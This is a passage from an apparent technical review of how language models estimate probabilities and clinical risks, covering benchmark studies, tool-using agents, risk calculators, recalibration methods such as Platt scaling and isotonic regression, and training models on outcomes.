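All five models beat the simple average on every benchmark, most of them by a factor of two to four. On Cybench and CyberGym, though, that average was the only baseline, and it ignores how capable each system is. A person who knew the field might have done as well as the panels by picking a rate between those of two similar systems. BountyBench had two more baselines. Averaging each system's results across task types gave estimates with a correlation of −0.42 with the real rates, and averaging the results for each task type gave a correlation of 0.79. The five models' estimates had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

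Lorenz and Fritz also removed parts of the prompt to see what the panels relied on. When the panels had the supplied rates but not the names of the systems or the benchmark, the correlation between estimates and real rates was −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. With full information, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.92. Most of the gain came from the names of the AI systems.

The correlations are negative because a panel that stays near the average of the rates it is given will rank the systems backwards. Suppose three systems have success rates of 10%, 20% and 60%. The other two average 40% when the weakest system is missing and 15% when the strongest is missing, so the panel's estimate is higher for the weakest system than for the strongest.

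The supplied rates showed what level of success was normal on that benchmark, and the models used their own knowledge to rank the systems by strength. This combination suits language models well because they tend to rank outcomes correctly but misjudge how likely they are.

Retrieved data helps less with cases outside the range of the known ones. On CyberGym, the largest errors came when the missing system was better than every system in the prompt. The panelists also gave a plausible range for each estimate, but these ranges contained the real rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

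General background documents help less than rates for close neighbors. In a conference abstract, *Evaluating LLM-assisted elicitation of conditional probabilities in causal networks*, Kandris, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used such documents to fill in a network that predicts how urban greening affects runoff and local climate. They compared human experts, models on their own, and open models that could retrieve passages from a curated set of evidence.

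Their network combines causes with a rule called a noisy-OR gate:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Each p is the chance that one cause produces the effect by itself, and the leak is the chance that the effect happens without any of the listed causes. Suppose the leak for street flooding is 5%, a heavy storm has a p of 30% and a blocked drain has a p of 40%. With both causes present, the chance of flooding is 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 60%. If a model estimates the two p values as 50% and 60% instead, the result is 81%. Both sets of numbers rank the four possible situations in the same order, from neither cause to storm only, drain only and both.

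Kandris and colleagues found much the same pattern. The models' probabilities were consistent with each other and stable when the researchers repeated the questions, and the completed networks ranked scenarios in a plausible order of risk. But individual probabilities still differed from the experts', and in some tests with extreme weather or failing infrastructure the errors spread to later parts of the network. Open models with retrieval did about as well as proprietary ones and made it easier to trace where a number came from. Because that comparison changes both the model and the retrieval, it doesn't isolate the effect of the retrieved evidence. The abstract gives no error figures, and the study judged the estimates against expert opinion, not recorded outcomes.

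### Raw data and tools

A model with access to individual records can calculate a rate itself, so it doesn't depend on someone having published the right one. Li and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with BioStudyBench, which has 25 tasks based on newly published biomedical studies. Each task names a public data source and asks a neutral question. The model works as an agent that can run programs and take many steps on its own. It has to download the files, read the documentation, select the right people, apply the survey weights and choose a statistical method.

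Each of eight models attempted every task three times this way, with a limit of 90 minutes and 300 turns, and three times without data or tools, relying only on its training. An answer passed if its main estimate fell inside the 95% confidence interval in the published paper. If the paper reported only an association, the answer had to match its direction and statistical significance.

| Model | Passed from prior knowledge | Passed with data and tools | Gain in points |
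|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% | 94.7% | 44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 94.7% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 93.3% | 47 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.7% | 81.3% | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.3% | 76.0% | 51 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.0% | 74.7% | 51 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 26.7% | 66.7% | 40 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0% | 56.0% | 32 |

Every model improved a great deal with access to data. Each corrected between 69% and 84% of its earlier errors and rarely got wrong what it had previously got right. Because each model did the same tasks with and without data, differences between models or questions can't explain the gain. Small differences between rows mean little, however, because one task is worth 4 points in each run.

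The main worry with such a test is that the agent might find the published answer instead of working it out. All 25 papers first appeared between July and September 2026, after the latest training cutoff of the eight models, and Li and colleagues excluded 95 candidates because earlier versions were already online. They switched off web search, blocked the target papers and limited the literature tools to records from before the cutoff. None of the 8,071 records returned in 17,429 tool calls had a later date. An older page could still contain the answer, but copying is unlikely to explain gains this large.

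Task selection probably inflates the gain somewhat. Li and colleagues gave lower priority to papers whose findings GPT-6 Sol had guessed correctly from the question alone, and data can help more when the findings are hard to guess.

The BioStudyBench agents had no page with the answer to read, so they succeeded by analyzing data, which is a different skill from finding a figure and trusting it. The models are also more than a year newer than GPT-4.1, and the scoring is different. These results therefore don't show that retrieval works or that the web-search test was a fluke. Still, analyzing data may be a way to avoid the earlier failure. Nine of the 11 web-search tasks came from a drug-use survey whose data are public, so a recent agent could download the data and calculate marijuana use by education, race and sex.

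The failures show which steps remain difficult. In one task, the published median share of costs that non-profit hospitals spent on administration was 17.9%. GLM 5.3 answered 20.4% because it used a different cost column. It also calculated 17.4% from the right column, but reported that only as a side check. In another task, GLM 5.3 got the odds ratio right (0.92) and wrote in its report that there was no significant association, but entered "negative" as the direction in its formal answer. GPT-6 Luna failed to get any data for a task on deaths after medical procedures and declined to give a number. That counted as a failure, though it is better for a user than an invented rate.

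An answer passes if it agrees with the paper, but Li and colleagues note that a faulty analysis can produce the right number and a defensible analysis can produce a different one. Many of the answers are odds ratios or trends, which don't give a person's probability without a base rate from the same population.

Even in a dataset of individual records, few people will match a narrow enough question. Suppose a health survey includes 60 non-smoking women of about the same age and weight as the woman with fatigue, and 6 of them have diabetes. The rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%. To get a more precise estimate, the agent would have to fit a regression that also uses data from other women in the survey, and its answer would then depend on how well it chose that model.

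### Clinical risk calculators

For many medical questions, researchers have already fitted such a formula to data from many patients. Doctors use these formulas through online calculators, and a language model can too, if it picks the right formula and enters the right values.

Early chatbots couldn't reproduce the formulas unaided. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, to estimate the ten-year heart risk of 500 invented patients, and compared its answers with the results of a standard US formula. The estimates correlated at 0.46 with the formula's results but were consistently too low, and they changed when the researchers repeated the question. They also rose when the researchers described the patients' clinic as serving low-income patients, and fell when they described it as being in a wealthy suburb, although the formula uses neither fact.

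Newer models still have trouble with the calculation, and it is now clearer that this is the weak point. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026) gave 11 models 30 invented cases. The models had to identify the risk factors, calculate a ten-year risk with the European SCORE2 formula, and assign each patient to one of three risk categories.

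The models extracted the risk factors almost perfectly. But the best model's agreement with a committee of cardiologists on the final category was only 0.69, on a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, and 10 of the 11 models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it. When the researchers put the models' extracted values into the real SCORE2 formula, for the patients it applies to, agreement rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for all the models. Eight individual doctors, working without that help, had reached 0.52.

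This result also locates the error more precisely than most population tests can. The models had the right facts about each patient, and the formula was public, but they could not reliably apply the formula to the facts.

*Development of an LLM Pipeline Exceeding Physician-documented Cardiovascular Risk Scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the records of 255 real heart patients in Germany. The task was to calculate three scores for the risk of bleeding, stroke, or death after heart surgery. The paper compared the models working alone, with retrieved reference material, and in a pipeline where the model only extracts facts from the reports and ordinary software calculates the scores. Experts determined the correct scores.

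| Method | Agreement with experts (1 is perfect) | Typical error (root mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Models with retrieval | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Pipeline with calculator | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Treating doctors | 0.31 | 1.34 |

Retrieval cut the typical error by two thirds but barely improved agreement, probably because the error measure squares each error, which gives the largest ones the most weight. The retrieved material may have prevented very large errors while leaving many scores slightly wrong. The calculator improved agreement much more, but the pipeline also contained knowledge selected by experts, so the calculator may not account for the whole gain.

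When there are hundreds of calculators, choosing one is a separate problem. In *RiskAgent*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to fill three roles. The "Decider" picks a calculator from a search program's short list. The "Executor" takes the required values from the patient's description and runs the calculator. The "Reviewer" checks the result and can send the other two back to try again.

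RiskAgent correctly answered 76.3% of 6,176 multiple-choice questions with numerical answers, on which guessing would score 25%. Without tools, GPT-4o scored 38.4% and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 58.8%.

The comparison favors RiskAgent because the correct answers came from the same 387 calculators that RiskAgent could use and its rivals could not. GPT-4o invented patient values, and the calculators turned them into scores. The test shows that a small model can learn to find and operate the right tool about three times out of four. On the risk questions in a separate benchmark of medical calculations, adding the tools raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.5% to 52.9%. The small version of RiskAgent got only 19.6% of those questions right, compared with 11.3% for the Llama model it is based on.

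Newer designs are meant to work without the fixed library. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), a model looks up the rules for a score, writes a program to calculate it, tests the program on examples and repairs it if it fails. This would extend the approach to scores that nobody has programmed yet.

None of these studies compares the estimated risks with what later happened to patients. They measure whether a model reproduces a calculator's output or an expert's use of it, and a calculator can be badly calibrated. NICE Framingham, one of the British heart-risk models described earlier, overestimated patients' risks. A language model that copied it exactly would score 100% on a test like RiskAgent's and give users the same overestimates.

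The calculator also has to suit the patient. A formula fitted in one country or decade can be wrong in another, for the same reason a retrieved rate can, and the output won't show the error. In *Cohort-Aware Agents for Individualized Lung Cancer Risk Prediction* (2025), agents choose among lung cancer models according to the group of patients a person resembles. A sensible choice makes a mismatch less likely, but a hospital still has to compare the predictions with its own patients' outcomes to find out whether they are accurate.

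## Correcting the numbers with known outcomes

A hospital can use its own patients' outcomes to correct a model's predictions. This is easy if the model ranks patients well, because one rule can then convert every old estimate into a new one. If 10% of the patients given a 40% estimate have the outcome, the hospital can treat future 40% estimates as 10%. The ranking and the AUC stay the same as long as the rule always gives higher old estimates higher new ones.

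### A straight line on the log-odds scale

The most common rule is logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The parameter a adjusts the overall level of the predictions, which the calibration intercept measures, and b adjusts their spread, which the calibration slope measures. Together they can correct a wrong base rate and effects that are all too large or too small by the same factor. The rule assumes that the model makes no other kind of error.

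For the four groups in the earlier example, the line that best fits the log-odds of the true rates has a ≈ −2.01 and b ≈ 0.83. In group 3, the model's 40% has log-odds of −0.41. The corrected log-odds are −2.01 + 0.83 × (−0.41) = −2.35, which is a probability of 8.7%. The table also shows the results of changing only a and keeping b at 1.

| Group | True rate | Model | Corrected with a only | Corrected with a and b |
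|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 5% | 25% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 10% | 40% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 20% | 70% | 23.4% | 21.3% |
| Mean error | | 27 points | 1.7 points | 0.7 points |

The full correction lowers the Brier score from 0.176 to 0.079, which matches the score from predicting the true rates to three decimals. The AUC stays at 0.72. Most of the improvement comes from a, because the model's main fault was that all its estimates were too high.

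This correction looks better than it is because it was fitted and tested on the same people. Logistic recalibration always produces an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 on the data used to fit it, even if the correction is useless for anyone else. In practice, researchers have to fit a and b on one sample and test them on another.

In *MedJev*, which used data from real patients, the model's average predicted risk of death in hospital was 12 times the actual rate, but its AUC was 0.926, higher than the 0.902 of a conventional model trained on local records. Logistic recalibration with 50 to 200 labeled patients cut the model's ECE from 0.286 to 0.007. A constant forecast could match that ECE but could not rank patients, so the result is impressive only because recalibration preserved the model's ranking. But at a death rate of 2.6%, a random sample of 200 patients includes only about five deaths,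 so another sample could give a noticeably different correction. The fitted values of a and b also did not transfer consistently between medical tasks.

Recent frontier models have the same fault. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models the results of related experiments and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than that of a constant forecast. Logistic recalibration brought their calibration close to that of a model trained for the task. Telling the models to start from 50%, the correct base rate, improved calibration only modestly and made the ranking worse.

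### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the true risk never falls as the model's score rises, not that the relationship is a straight line. It finds the non-decreasing set of probabilities that fits the known outcomes with the smallest squared error. Where the observed rate falls from one score to the next, it merges the two scores and gives both their combined rate.

Suppose researchers have outcomes for only 20 people from each of the four groups, and find 1, 0, 2 and 4 cases. The observed rates are 5%, 0%, 10% and 20%. The first two rates are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression pools those two groups, which together have 1 case among 40 people. The corrected estimates are 2.5%, 2.5%, 10% and 20%.

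These are good estimates, but the first two groups are now tied. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much detail this merging removes from models' stated confidence in their answers. Across 22 combinations of model and task, isotonic regression reduced the number of different confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and to one in the worst cases. Logistic recalibration kept every level.

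Isotonic regression also assigns a risk of exactly 0% to the people with the lowest scores if the data happen to include no cases among them, even if their true risk is higher. Among 20 people with a true risk of 2%, the chance of seeing no cases is about two in three. *Beyond ECE* (2026) tested a conventional machine-learning model on 15 datasets and found dangerously overconfident predictions on 11 of them after isotonic regression, compared with 6 before any correction and 3 after logistic recalibration.

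With little data, the straight line usually works better. In *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), which tested cancer survival models, logistic recalibration largely fixed the probabilities, while isotonic regression failed in four of five test splits for all three models. Isotonic regression worked better in *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimated confidence in language models' answers. On subject areas absent from the training data, it cut the ECE from 0.271 to 0.080, but logistic recalibration cut it further, to 0.050.

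### How many outcomes a correction needs

Recalibrating on a small sample can do more harm than good. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested this in simulations where every patient's true risk was known. The models were conventional regressions and neural networks designed for tables, not language models. In one case, logistic recalibration on 100 more patients raised the average error of a network that had learned from 500 patients from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Recalibrating on 500 patients did little harm to models of this kind, but it helped much only where the original estimates were poor. Isotonic regression was the worst method at both sample sizes.

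A language model's error is usually much larger. In the four-group example, the model's odds are about 7.6 times too high. With outcomes for 100 random people from those groups, the 95% margin of error on a (with b fixed at 1) would be about ±0.7, or a factor of two in the odds. With 500 people, it would be a factor of about 1.4. A correction that could be off by a factor of two would greatly improve odds that are 7.6 times too high, but it would probably worsen estimates that were only 20% too high.

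The number of people with the outcome matters more than the sample size. If the outcome affects 1% of people, 100 records contain about one case, which is too few to fit a correction with two parameters.

### New populations

A correction fitted in one place can fail in another, because the model's answer depends only on the prompt. Suppose the odds of the outcome are twice as high in a second city, so the four true rates are 3.9%, 9.5%, 18.2% and 33.3%. If the prompts describe people the same way, the model gives the same answers as before, and the old correction turns them into 2.1%, 5.1%, 8.7% and 21.3%. The order is right, but the estimates are about half to two thirds of the true rates. Raising a by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, would correct them.

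For the appendicitis system in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, the correction for Regensburg patients would turn an estimate of 50% into roughly 5%. The system's estimates for Düsseldorf patients were about right on average, so the same correction would have made them far too low.

Ebrahim found on real clinical data that every model's calibration worsened when the outcome became more or less common, but recalibrating on 500 local patients largely corrected this. Recalibration can also be necessary in a new year, or with a new version of the language model or a reworded prompt, because an answer of 40% may then correspond to a different rate.

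### Differences between groups

One correction for everyone works only if a given score means the same thing in every group. Formally, for every group g and score r,

P(outcome | score = r, group = g) = r

In their 2024 census test, Cruz and colleagues plotted the share of people with a high income against the model's score, separately for the three largest racial categories. In the two worst models, Black people received lower scores than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. A single correction for everyone can't close that gap, so corrected scores that are right on average will still tend to be too low for Black people and too high for Asian people. The other models had no such striking gap, and some without instruction tuning erred in the opposite direction, so users would have to check each model separately.

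Fitting a and b separately for each group would repair these errors. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) does this with one correction per diagnosis. Separate corrections can also improve the ranking, because they can change the order of people from different groups. But every group needs enough known outcomes. Correcting for one trait at a time needs less data but can still miss combinations, as the simulated depression scores showed.

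### Cases in the wrong order

Recalibration cannot recover a distinction that the model failed to make. Suppose the model had given 70% to the group with a true rate of 10%, and 40% to the group with a true rate of 20%. Isotonic regression would merge the groups and give everyone 15%, which is calibrated but doesn't show who is at higher risk.

If the scores contain no information, b comes out near zero and everyone gets roughly the average rate. This would probably have happened with the census question about moving house. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports a similar effect across nine datasets, where logistic recalibration often cut the calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03 but compressed the scores into a narrow range near the average. The paper counts this as a fault of the method, but it may be the right result,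 because scores that contain little information about the outcome do not justify estimates far from the average.

### The model's estimate as a prior

Sometimes a user needs only one rate and has a few relevant cases. The model's estimate can then serve as a prior, as if it came from C earlier observations. If the model's estimate is q, and k of n real people have the outcome, the combined estimate is

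(C × q + k) / (C + n)

Statisticians call this a beta-binomial update, because the starting assumption is a beta distribution with parameters C × q and C × (1 − q).

Suppose a model gives a 40% chance of diabetes for women like the one with fatigue, while 10% of the women in a matching sample have it. The result depends on the value of C and the size of the sample:

| Weight of the model's estimate | No data | 3 of 30 women | 30 of 300 women |
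|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 5 observations | 40% | 14.3% | 10.5% |
| Worth 50 observations | 40% | 28.8% | 14.3% |

A bad estimate does little damage if it has little weight. To choose the weight, a user can look at how far the model has missed on similar questions with known answers. A beta distribution has a variance of q(1 − q)/(C + 1), so if e is the model's typical error,

C = q(1 − q)/e² − 1

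For an estimate of 40% and a typical error of 20 points, C = 0.24/0.04 − 1 = 5, so the estimate is worth 5 observations. With a typical error of 7 points, it would be worth about 48. This assumes that the errors fall on both sides of the truth. If the model is nearly always too high, it is better to recalibrate first and use the corrected number as the prior.

OpenEstimate found a gain from combining estimates with a few cases, and Nafar and colleagues found one when they filled in the probability tables of 80 Bayesian networks. They used the formula above and also a simpler weighted average,

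p = α × q + (1 − α) × r

where r is the rate in the data. They set α to one divided by the number of cases, so the model's estimate had a weight of a third with three cases and a tenth with ten. GPT-4o's tables combined with only three cases came closer to the original networks than 30 cases did alone.

That comparison makes the model look better than it is. With three or even 30 cases, many possible events get an estimated probability of zero, which greatly increases the KL divergence. Any prior removes these zeros, even one that gives every value the same probability. GPT-4o's tables were also a better prior than this uniform one, especially with 3 to 10 cases, which is stronger evidence that the model contributed knowledge. The tables still helped with 1,000 or more cases, because some combinations of conditions were rare in the data. When the researchers drew cases separately for every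 row of the tables, using the tables as a prior no longer improved the median error at large sample sizes.

### Fitting to known totals

Official totals can help when no individual outcomes are available. If a user knows the overall rate and has the model's estimates for a representative sample of people, the user can adjust a until the average estimate matches that rate. In the four-group example, the overall rate of 9.25% is enough to get the "a only" column in the first table.

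For simulated survey answers, researchers can instead adjust how much each simulated person counts. Suppose half the simulated people are college graduates but the census figure is 30%. Each graduate then gets a weight of 0.6 and everyone else a weight of 1.4. If 10% of the simulated graduates and 30% of the others smoke, the overall smoking rate rises from 20% to 24%. Adjusting the weights to match another trait, such as age, may disturb the match on education, so a method called iterative proportional fitting repeats the adjustments for each trait in turn until all the totals fit.

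In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026) tried this on health surveys that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had invented for Colorado and Mississippi. They fitted the simulated people to local census totals for age, race, sex, income and education. The table gives the average difference from the real survey over 14 questions, on a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (the maximum difference).

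| Simulated survey | Before fitting | After fitting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Colorado | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Colorado | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mississippi | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| GPT-4.1, Mississippi | 0.046 | 0.021 |

Populations built from the real survey scored 0.007 in both states, but they were being compared with the same survey they came from. The worst dataset improved most, but some answers became less accurate. For body weight in Mississippi, GPT-4.1's difference rose from 0.008 to 0.048. Fitting changes the mix of people but not the relationships the model invented between their traits and their health. Before fitting, errors in the mix may by chance have cancelled errors in the rates within groups. Health insurance remained the least accurate answer for both models in both states.

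### Training a model on probabilities

Developers can also change the model itself. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to avoid the usual round numbers. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into bins and gave each bin its own token. The final estimate is the average of the bins' values, weighted by the token probabilities, so it can fall between those values. Some of the training also used pairs of statements and penalized the model if it did not score the more likely one sufficiently higher.

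The method clearly improved ranking. On a test of how likely one sentence makes another, the trained 14-billion-parameter model's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.81 with people's judgments, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1, which didn't have this training. But the model was trained to match human judgments and other models' estimates, so if those sources put a 2% risk at 10%, it will learn to estimate 10% too.

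Igoe and colleagues trained on outcomes instead. They had 32,000 training hypotheses in each of three areas of biology, and rewarded an open Qwen model according to

reward = 1 − (p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if not. This rewards honest probabilities. If the true chance is 20%, answering 20% costs 0.16 on average, while answering 0% costs 0.20 and answering 50% costs 0.25. The trained models had better Brier scores than a constant forecast in all three areas. The best version, which outputs a number directly instead of writing it, reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for Claude Opus 5. Unlike recalibration, training improved the ranking as well as the numbers.

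These results seem to conflict with those of Plečko and colleagues, who found little benefit from training on stories about people sampled from real surveys. One possible explanation is that they used few stories. Another is that they trained their models to predict every word of a story, when only a few of those words indicated whether the person smoked or had diabetes. A story could also mention smoking before the person's age, in which case the model was not trained to predict smoking from age. The researchers expected the greatest improvement in the token probabilities, which this training adjusts directly, but found no consistent gain there either. They chose not to train on the survey's summary figures because they wanted to test whether models could learn rates from examples, but a developer who only wants accurate answers would have no reason to avoid training on those figures.

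*TRIAGE* supports the explanation about rewards. After training on example answers alone, its model had an average ECE of 0.180 on hospital records. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers instead of having it imitate examples, lowered the error to 0.038. Its ranking of risks improved only slightly.

Even what a model learns from training on outcomes may not carry over to a new subject. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its calibration carried over but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. Calibration was easy to carry over because exactly half the hypotheses were true in every area. A model trained this way would probably still need a new value of *a* wherever the outcome is more or less common than in its training data.
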